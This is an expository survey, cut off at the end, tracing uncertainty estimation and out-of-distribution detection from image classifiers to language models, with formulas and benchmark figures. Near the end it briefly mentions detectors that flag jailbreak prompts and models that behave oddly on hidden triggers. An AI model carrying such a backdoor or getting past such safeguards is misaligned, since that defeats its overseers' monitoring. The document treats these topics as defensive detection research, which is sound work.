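# From out-of-distribution detection and calibration research to language-model uncertainty

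## Uncertainty in classifiers and in language models: the basic concepts

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means attaching to a model's output a measure of how far people should trust it. A machine-learning model is a program built from example data, using a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit that data. Even good models make mistakes, and the mistakes often look exactly like correct outputs. A measure of trust lets a hospital send a doubtful scan to a radiologist, or a self-driving car rely on another sensor when its camera system gives a weak signal.

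Between about 2016 and 2022, most of this research dealt with classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers have since turned to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They kept much of the older vocabulary, some of which doesn't suit language models well.

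### What a classifier outputs

For each input a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier predicts "cat", and researchers usually take the highest probability, 84.4%, as its confidence.

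Exponentials grow fast, so a modest change in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. Raising the "cat" logit from 3 to 5 raises the confidence to 97.6%. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes for every input, and the list has no "none of these" option. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned an average probability of 91% to its predicted digit.

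### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Statisticians describe the source of a classifier's training data, such as one hospital's scanners, as a probability distribution. Distribution shift means that the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution, for example because they come from another hospital's scanners. These inputs are called out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the old labels still apply, as when a model trained on photographs of cats receives a cartoon cat. In a semantic shift, none of the model's labels is correct, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of an airplane.

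For any output, we can ask whether the input is unfamiliar and whether the answer is wrong. Either can be true without the other. A classifier may correctly label a cartoon cat, which is unfamiliar, but mislabel a blurred photograph from the training source, which is familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two questions as separate tasks but used the same number, the highest softmax probability, for both, which may be one reason later work so often conflated them. Inconsistent terminology has added to the confusion. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found that several research communities had worked independently on nearly the same problem, under different names that people use interchangeably.

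The standard metric for evaluating scores in both tasks is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives each input an anomaly score, a number meant to be higher for unfamiliar or abnormal cases. Two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input, and the anomaly scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

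Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC. If one input in a hundred is abnormal, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem and does not require researchers to choose an alarm threshold. But Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that it can make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. With one anomaly per thousand inputs, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of normal inputs raises more than a hundred false alarms for each anomaly it catches.

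Li and colleagues used AUROC to show how confidence in a label can fail as a measure of familiarity. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, contains many pictures that show several kinds of object at once. A classifier trained on ImageNet reasonably spreads its probability over several labels for such a picture, even though the picture is familiar. Confidence-based scores distinguished these pictures from pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite failure also occurs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two classes. Li and colleagues conclude that training a classifier only on its listed classes does not push it to learn what distinguishes other objects from them. Their criticism applies much less to using confidence to detect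 wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the highest softmax probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.93 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Weather forecasting supplies the usual example: if it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for a classifier as

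P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the model's confidence. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, in other words, about 80 should be right. The most common measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so it doesn't identify which 20 of the 100 are wrong. It also depends on the source of the questions, so a calibrated model can become miscalibrated under distribution shift.

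Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it rains on 70% of days in a town. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster announces 60% before every wet day and 55% before every dry one. These forecasts are badly calibrated, but anyone who notices the pattern can tell exactly when it will rain. With wet days as the positive cases, the first forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second has an AUROC of 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

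Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployed systems because it doesn't measure whether the confidence scores are meaningful. That seems right when a person reads the score and acts on it. It is less convincing when a company only wants to send the least trustworthy tenth of its answers to a human checker, because that only requires ranking the answers.

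### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the two sources of uncertainty by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning it is inherent in the question and no amount of study removes it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and looking the word up in a dictionary removes it.

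In language models, aleatoric uncertainty often comes from ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has no single answer until someone specifies the sport. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a clear question about an obscure fact. A chatbot should ask what the user meant in the first case, and hedge or look the fact up in the second.

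The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes may overlap when the data record one feature of each case but separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the formal definitions contradict each other. Suppose a learner has ruled out every hypothesis about a coin except two: it always lands heads, or it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under definitions based on how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but almost zero under definitions based on how many remain. They add that the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question is no longer irreducible once a chatbot can ask a follow-up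 question.

The separation is also hard in practice. Nahum and colleagues tested several methods for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and the best reached an average AUROC of 0.63 over three collections of questions. The everyday distinction is still worth keeping, mainly because it helps in deciding what to do next.

### Why safety researchers took an interest

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) was one of two research agendas that brought these ideas into AI safety. It listed ways in which AI systems might cause accidents and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. In the section on distributional change, the robot uses harsh cleaning materials in an office because they worked well on factory floors, or tries to wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one. The main concern was a model that is both wrong and confident. If a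 diagnostic system is wrong but highly confident, for example, nobody flags the case for a doctor. The paper proposed that a model facing a new distribution should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue the values people intend) and systemic safety. Monitoring included anomaly detection and calibration. The researchers wanted anomaly detectors to warn human operators of hazards and catch new kinds of misuse, with few enough false alarms that operators would keep paying attention. Calibrated probabilities would help people decide when to override a system.

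Hendrycks and Gimpel cite the 2016 agenda in their opening paragraph as a reason to study error detection. Dan Hendrycks later led the 2021 agenda, and Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-authored both. In the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues also looked beyond classifiers and asked for models that write free-form sentences and paragraphs and attach calibrated confidence to them.

### What a language model changes

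Mechanically, a language model is also a classifier. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The answers are sequences of these tokens and don't come from a fixed list.

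The classifier's tools apply directly to multiple-choice questions, because one token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If those wordings had probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, the model would give Paris a probability of 90%, but no single wording more than 40%. Length also lowers a sentence's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten tokens at 90% each come to about 35%.

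Judging correctness also takes more work, since a person or another model has to decide whether a free-form answer is right. A language model's "confidence" could mean its token probabilities, a figure it states when asked, or behaviour such as hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that one of these can be well calibrated while another is not, and they describe how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text as an unsolved problem in 2026.

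"Unfamiliar" is harder to define for modern language models, because they learn from much of the public internet and developers seldom disclose exactly what the training data contain. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the possibility that parts of a supposedly new test were in a model's training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar as blurred for such models. To get inputs that were certainly new, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a small model trained from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it text with typos.

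Language models still face distribution shift. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), broad training data widen a model's coverage, but the goals, the tools and the form of the interaction can still differ from anything in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some models may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because such a question is probably rare in the training data.

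The main example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" separates unfamiliar inputs from wrong answers more clearly than classifiers ever did. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model lacked the fact, but questions about birthdays are common on the internet, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have little to react to. The paper also derives a rough lower limit on such errors: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fitted to that data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

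That limit applies to base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant in a second stage called post-training. They train it on examples of good responses to instructions (instruction tuning) and then often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, for instance from human raters.

Base models tend to be calibrated, plausibly because their training rewards accurate predictions of text. If a base model puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from those answers would make its predictions more accurate, so training should remove any gap that the model can easily correct. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one step of this argument and partly support the rest. Their experiments are consistent with it. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters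 (the adjustable numbers inside a model), base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated once the researchers grouped answers by meaning. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering.

Post-training seems to alter a language model's confidence far more than its knowledge. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the version after reinforcement learning from human feedback averaged 74.0%. The calibration plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly lost calibration afterwards. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the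 base version.

It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused most of the harm and reinforcement learning from human feedback added little, but the models it tested were small by today's standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones. There is little public evidence on current systems because developers have largely stopped publishing it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results for each family but no calibration results for any of them.

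## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Researchers have proposed many such scores for classifiers. Four became standard points of comparison, and all four work on an already trained classifier.

### Four scores

The simplest score is based on maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the negative of a classifier's highest class probability as an anomaly score, so less confident predictions score higher. Their test became the template for the field. They trained a classifier on one collection of images, mixed that collection's test images with images from elsewhere, and measured how well the score separated the two groups. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.95 against photographs of scenes and 0.97 against random noise. On text, the score separated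 film reviews from other kinds of review about as well, but it worked less well when the sources were more alike. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on Wall Street Journal articles, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blog posts.

The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on the scene photographs was 72%, which would not seem unusual on its own. The method works because the classifier was, on average, even more confident on familiar images.

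Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, widened the gap with a method called ODIN. It divides all the logits by a number T, as high as 1,000, before applying softmax. With the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the top probability drops from 84.4% to 33.39%, just above one third. The excess over one third is almost exactly proportional to how far the top logit is above the average logit, so the exponentials no longer push very confident predictions together near 100%. Researchers also divide logits by a number to correct overconfidence, but Salehi and colleagues note that this number is much smaller.

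ODIN also changes each pixel slightly before the classifier sees the image:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)),

where S is the top probability after dividing by T, ε is a small step, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction of change in each pixel that raises S. Attackers use nearly the same calculation in reverse to fool classifiers. Here the nudge tends to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for foreign ones. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and foreign images cropped from ImageNet, AUROC rose from 0.953 to 0.991. At a threshold that let 95% of familiar images through, the share of foreign images that also slipped through fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

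Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's T and ε using 1,000 images from the same out-of-distribution dataset that they then tested on. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but later results cast doubt on that.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked inside the network. Just before it computes logits, a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers called features. Lee and colleagues averaged the training images' features within each class, which gives a centre μ_c for class c. They also computed a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the class centres and which features vary together. The confidence score of an input x with features f(x) is

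M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, measured in units of normal variation. Suppose one feature usually varies by about 1, another by about 10, and the two are unrelated. A difference of 5 from the centre then adds 25 to the squared distance on the first feature but only 0.25 on the second. The full method also makes a small ODIN-like change to the input and combines the distances from several layers of the network.

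Lee and colleagues compared the detectors after tuning their settings in two ways. One used images from the foreign collection, and the other used only familiar images and versions of them altered to fool the classifier. The table gives AUROC for the ResNet network design. The training sets include CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Trained on / foreign images | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on foreign images | Mahalanobis, tuned on foreign images | ODIN, tuned without them | Mahalanobis, tuned without them |
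|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.865 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.984 | 0.720 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 / scenes | 0.758 | 0.856 | 0.982 | 0.819 | 0.823 |

Without examples of the unfamiliar images, ODIN did worse than plain softmax on house numbers, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by about 14 points on CIFAR-100. The near-perfect figures therefore depend partly on knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, and operators usually don't know this.

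The energy score avoids tuning. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a group that included ODIN's co-author Yixuan Li, started from the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 3, 1, 0 and 13, 11, 10 give identical probabilities. The energy

E(x) = −T · log(exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)),

where f₁ to f_K are the logits, keeps their overall size. With T set to 1, the two examples have energies of about −3.2 and −13.2. Training tends to push energy down on familiar inputs, so high energy counts as suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gave a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

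For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using the energy score instead of softmax raised average AUROC across six collections of unfamiliar images only from 0.909 to 0.919. Energy did slightly worse than softmax on two of the six. The gain was larger when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, where the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 51% to 33%.

### Failures on images

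A classifier learns only to tell its classes apart. An alternative is a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. It assigns each image a likelihood, so an operator could reject images with a low one. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. The model assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, at 2.39 against 3.46 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. That gap of about one bit applies to each of an image's 3,072 colour values, so the total difference per image is very large. Models trained on clothing pictures likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model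 trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

For example, suppose a model is trained on numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then given numbers that all lie within 0.01 of 0. Each of these numbers has a higher likelihood than a typical training example, though they plainly come from a different source. Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis points to a similar explanation. For the models simple enough to analyse, they attributed the higher likelihoods to the averages and variances of the training data and the unfamiliar data, and to the curvature of the model's likelihood.

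Confidence-based detectors failed on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built to defeat them in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). The researchers took a large version of ImageNet and removed every image belonging to the 1,000 classes on which standard classifiers train. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet classifier confidently placed in one of those classes, then selected clear pictures by hand. ImageNet-O includes T. rex, for example, which looks similar to triceratops, one of the 1,000 classes.

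The researchers reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to AUROC but accounts for how rare anomalies are. Random guessing scores about 16.7% on this test, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Maximum softmax probability scored 16.2% with the ResNet and 24.8% with the best of the vision transformers, a newer network design. The researchers chose images that fooled one classifier, which guaranteed a bad result for that classifier. The same images also fooled networks not used in the selection, which is more informative. The paper left out ODIN because ODIN needs foreign images for tuning, and it did not report the Mahalanobis or energy scores. It is therefore strong evidence against using confidence to detect near neighbours, but weaker evidence against the other scores.

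### The wrong question

Li and colleagues extend their objection to confidence scores, described in the previous section, to distance scores. They argue that no refinement of either kind of score can succeed in general, because neither measures whether an input comes from a different source. Distance scores measure only whether the input looks unusual in the features the classifier learned for its own classes. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

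Even when the useful features exist, the detector has no way to identify them. When Li and colleagues restricted a Mahalanobis detector to the combinations of features that best exposed a given unfamiliar dataset, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator can't choose the right ones without knowing what kind of unfamiliar inputs to expect.

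They also reject the usual fixes. Adding a distance score to a confidence score helps on some datasets but not others. Adding an "anything else" class works only when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", and it flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but missed hamsters and mice. Methods that measure epistemic uncertainty have a different problem, because that uncertainty shrinks to zero with unlimited training data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

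Their treatment of generative models explains the house-number result more generally. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is foreign depends on the ratio

p(x | foreign source) / p(x | training source).

A generative model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between foreign and familiar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same low likelihood, yet the foreign source often produces values near 2 and almost never produces values near −2. A model centred far to the left of 0 would fit the familiar data badly but detect foreign inputs better, because it would assign lower likelihoods to inputs further to the right.

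The argument is convincing about new classes that resemble old ones, and it accounts well for ImageNet-O. It is less convincing as a reason to abandon the scores. An operator who mainly fears clearly foreign inputs, such as a blank scan or a photograph of the wrong body part, can tolerate a detector that confuses cats with dogs. Li and colleagues concede that training on many classes generally improves detection. By their own figures, even the best possible feature-based score would leave an error of a little over 5% on a hard ImageNet test for the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data. Existing scores did much worse than that, so better scores could still reduce the error, though only with some idea of what to look for.

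### From images to text

Language models are generative models of text, so the problem with likelihood applies to them too. An improbable question is an unreliable warning sign, because a simple sum phrased in an odd way is improbable text but easy to answer, and the birthday question in the previous section was the opposite case. Even a perfect measure of how familiar the wording is would be a poor guide to whether the answer will be right.

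Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the distance score from classifiers to models that summarise and translate. They cite Lee and colleagues for the formula, which Jie Ren and co-author Balaji Lakshminarayanan had already refined for classifiers. Lakshminarayanan also co-wrote the house-number study.

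A summarisation model trained on BBC news articles sometimes produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary when given articles from CNN. As a baseline for detecting unfamiliar articles, the researchers used the perplexity of the model's own summary, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the summary's tokens. This is the nearest counterpart to maximum softmax probability. It had an AUROC of 0.424 for telling CNN and Daily Mail articles apart from BBC ones, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

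The distance score works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer. Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states over the input, or over the output, to get one list per text. They fitted a bell curve to the lists from the training data and computed the Mahalanobis distance, MD. They then fitted another to a broad collection of web text and subtracted the distance to that one:

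relative distance = MD(training data) − MD(web text).

Apart from constants, a Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the logarithm of a bell curve's density, so subtracting one distance from another gives the logarithm of a ratio of two densities. Li and colleagues later said a detector needs this kind of comparison. Like their "anything else" class, the comparison depends on the background text being representative of the inputs the detector receives.

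The relative distance on the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and at least 0.993 on Reddit stories and chat transcripts. A plain classifier trained to separate BBC text from web text did slightly better on the news articles but was worse at ranking mildly unfamiliar texts below very unfamiliar ones. Three other adapted classifier-based detection methods were generally not competitive.

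In translation, it was unclear whether detectors should flag all out-of-distribution texts or only those the model translates badly. Legal texts were labeled out-of-distribution, but every method failed to flag them, with AUROCs of about 0.5 or lower. These texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated them better than the other out-of-distribution collections, so missing them was a detection failure that did no harm to users.

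Ren and colleagues therefore studied when the model should withhold its output, which they called selective generation. They had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 and measured how well each score's ranking agreed with the ratings, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. On BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the output distance. On a mixture of BBC articles and three unfamiliar collections, it was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for the distance. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415. Distance is a poor predictor of which familiar articles the model will summarise badly, but it detects the unfamiliar ones, on which perplexity becomes unreliable. When the researchers withheld the lowest-ranked summaries first, those of Reddit stories and chat transcripts were removed earliest.

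### Harmful requests as unfamiliar inputs

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mainly tried to make an assistant harmless by training it to respond well in conversation. In a side experiment, they used the same formula to test whether a filter could reject harmful requests without being trained on any.

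They fitted the bell curve to the model's hidden states on ordinary requests for help and treated distance from it as a sign that an input was unfamiliar. Their data had no classes, so they adapted the relative distance by subtracting a version of the distance that ignores how features vary together. They cite both Lee and colleagues and the work on relative distance for classifiers. The best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters.

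This design doesn't need a list of known harms, but it treats all departures from ordinary requests alike, including eccentric but innocent questions. Showing the filter ten harmful requests raised the AUROC to 0.94. A model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten examples, about the same as the largest model with none. Ten examples therefore made up for a several-thousandfold difference in model size, which agrees with the tuning results on images. The next section covers the deliberate use of such examples in training.

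### Use on language models in 2025 and 2026

Mahalanobis distance has carried over to language models more visibly than the other three scores. ODIN's small pixel changes have no direct counterpart in text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Maximum softmax probability is still used in the form of an answer's token probability, but researchers now use it mostly to judge whether the answer is right, which was the other half of Hendrycks and Gimpel's original proposal.

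Researchers now also use distance scores to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists Lee and colleagues' distance among the methods. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares the plain distance, the relative distance and hybrids that average the percentile ranks of a distance and a probability score. The hybrids closely resemble Ren and colleagues' combined score, though the paper credits them to a separate 2023 method.

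This newer work uses different reference data. With a classifier, researchers fitted the bell curves to its training data. The 2026 comparison fits them to example answers for each task, so a large distance means "unlike the examples collected for this task" rather than "unlike anything in training". In security, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) similarly fits the distance to legitimate prompts and uses it to flag prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Researchers also apply the distance to models that usually behave normally but act oddly on certain triggers, which a later section on mechanistic anomaly detection covers. Changing the reference data avoids the question of what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet, but it makes the result only as good as the collection of examples.

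Some recent methods resemble earlier ones without a documented link between them. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) deals with systems that answer from documents supplied in the prompt. It measures the distance between the hidden states of the response and those of the prompt, and treats a large distance as a sign that the response departs from the documents. Liang and colleagues used the same statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, in 2017 to measure how far apart two image collections were, but it is a general statistical tool and the resemblance may go no further.

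It is uncertain how much any of this adds in practice. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the signals available from a model's output into one strong baseline for predicting errors. Adding hidden states to that baseline raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. They did not test distance scores specifically, but a distance score is computed from the same hidden states and is unlikely to extract much more from them than a trained detector can. A high AUROC for a distance score on its own is therefore weak evidence that a system needs it to predict wrong answers. The case for distance scores is stronger when an operator wants to stop strange requests before the model has produced any output to examine.

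## Training on examples of the unfamiliar

The best Mahalanobis results in the previous section came from tuning on the same out-of-distribution dataset used for testing, which an operator usually can't do. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead trained the classifier on any large collection of out-of-distribution examples they could download, then tested whether it recognised kinds it hadn't been trained on.

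### Outlier Exposure

The method adds one term to the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

average of −log f_y(x) over the normal data + λ · average of H(U; f(x′)) over the outliers.

Here f_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class of a normal input x. H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output on an outlier x′, which equals −(1/K)(log f₁(x′) + … + log f_K(x′)) for K classes. It is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. With three classes the minimum is about 1.10, while the confident "cat" prediction from the first section (84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%) gives about 1.84. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. An earlier method had used the uniform penalty on artificial images, and the new part was using real and varied outliers.

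Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned trained classifiers with the extra term. They used separate outliers for training and testing and did not tune the method to any test collection. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability for each classifier, averaged over eight to ten kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Classifier trained on | Outliers used in training | AUROC before | AUROC after |
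|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs from the web | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs from the web | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, small images) | other ImageNet classes | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | other ImageNet classes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | Wikipedia sentences | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

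At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate on familiar images fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, while its classification error rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

The best evidence that the effect carries over to new kinds of outlier comes from a classifier of house numbers. It was trained with ordinary web photographs as outliers, yet its false alarm rate against icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The method also partly fixed the failure in the previous section's generative-model example, where a model of CIFAR-10 images detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.158, far worse than guessing. Exposure to outliers raised this to 0.758.

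The choice of outliers strongly affects the results. Training on images with added noise taught the classifier to recognise only that noise. Images from a generator network, trained to produce examples near the boundaries between classes, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, and adding real photographs raised it to 0.972. Variety also mattered more than quantity. Training on ten classes of outlier worked noticeably worse than training on thirty, but going from thirty to fifty added almost nothing. In the text experiments, the researchers had to make the Wikipedia sentences more like the task's own data, because otherwise the classifier could identify the outliers from an easy cue.

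### Where it stops working

The averages in the table don't show how little the method helped when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757 for the CIFAR-100 classifier tested against CIFAR-10 images, and from 0.615 to 0.631 for the Places365 classifier tested against 69 scene categories missing from its training set. Some of the largest gains came on random noise and coloured blobs, which a deployed system is less likely to meet than a new kind of scene.

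Outlier Exposure also failed on the most important image benchmark of the time. In an appendix to the ImageNet-O paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they left the method out because its creators could not get it to work on the full 1,000-class ImageNet at the standard resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, though it had worked on Tiny ImageNet at 64 by 64. Hendrycks was also the first author of the Outlier Exposure paper, so he was reporting a failure of his own method. The appendix gives no cause, but the size of the training set alone is an unlikely one, since the method worked on Places365, which has 1.8 million photographs.

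*Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, cites evidence that methods like Outlier Exposure often make it harder to detect mistakes on the classes the classifier was trained on. For an operator who cares mostly about wrong answers, that loss would outweigh the gain in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues also argue that their objection to confidence scores, described in the previous section, applies to Outlier Exposure.

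### The default answer

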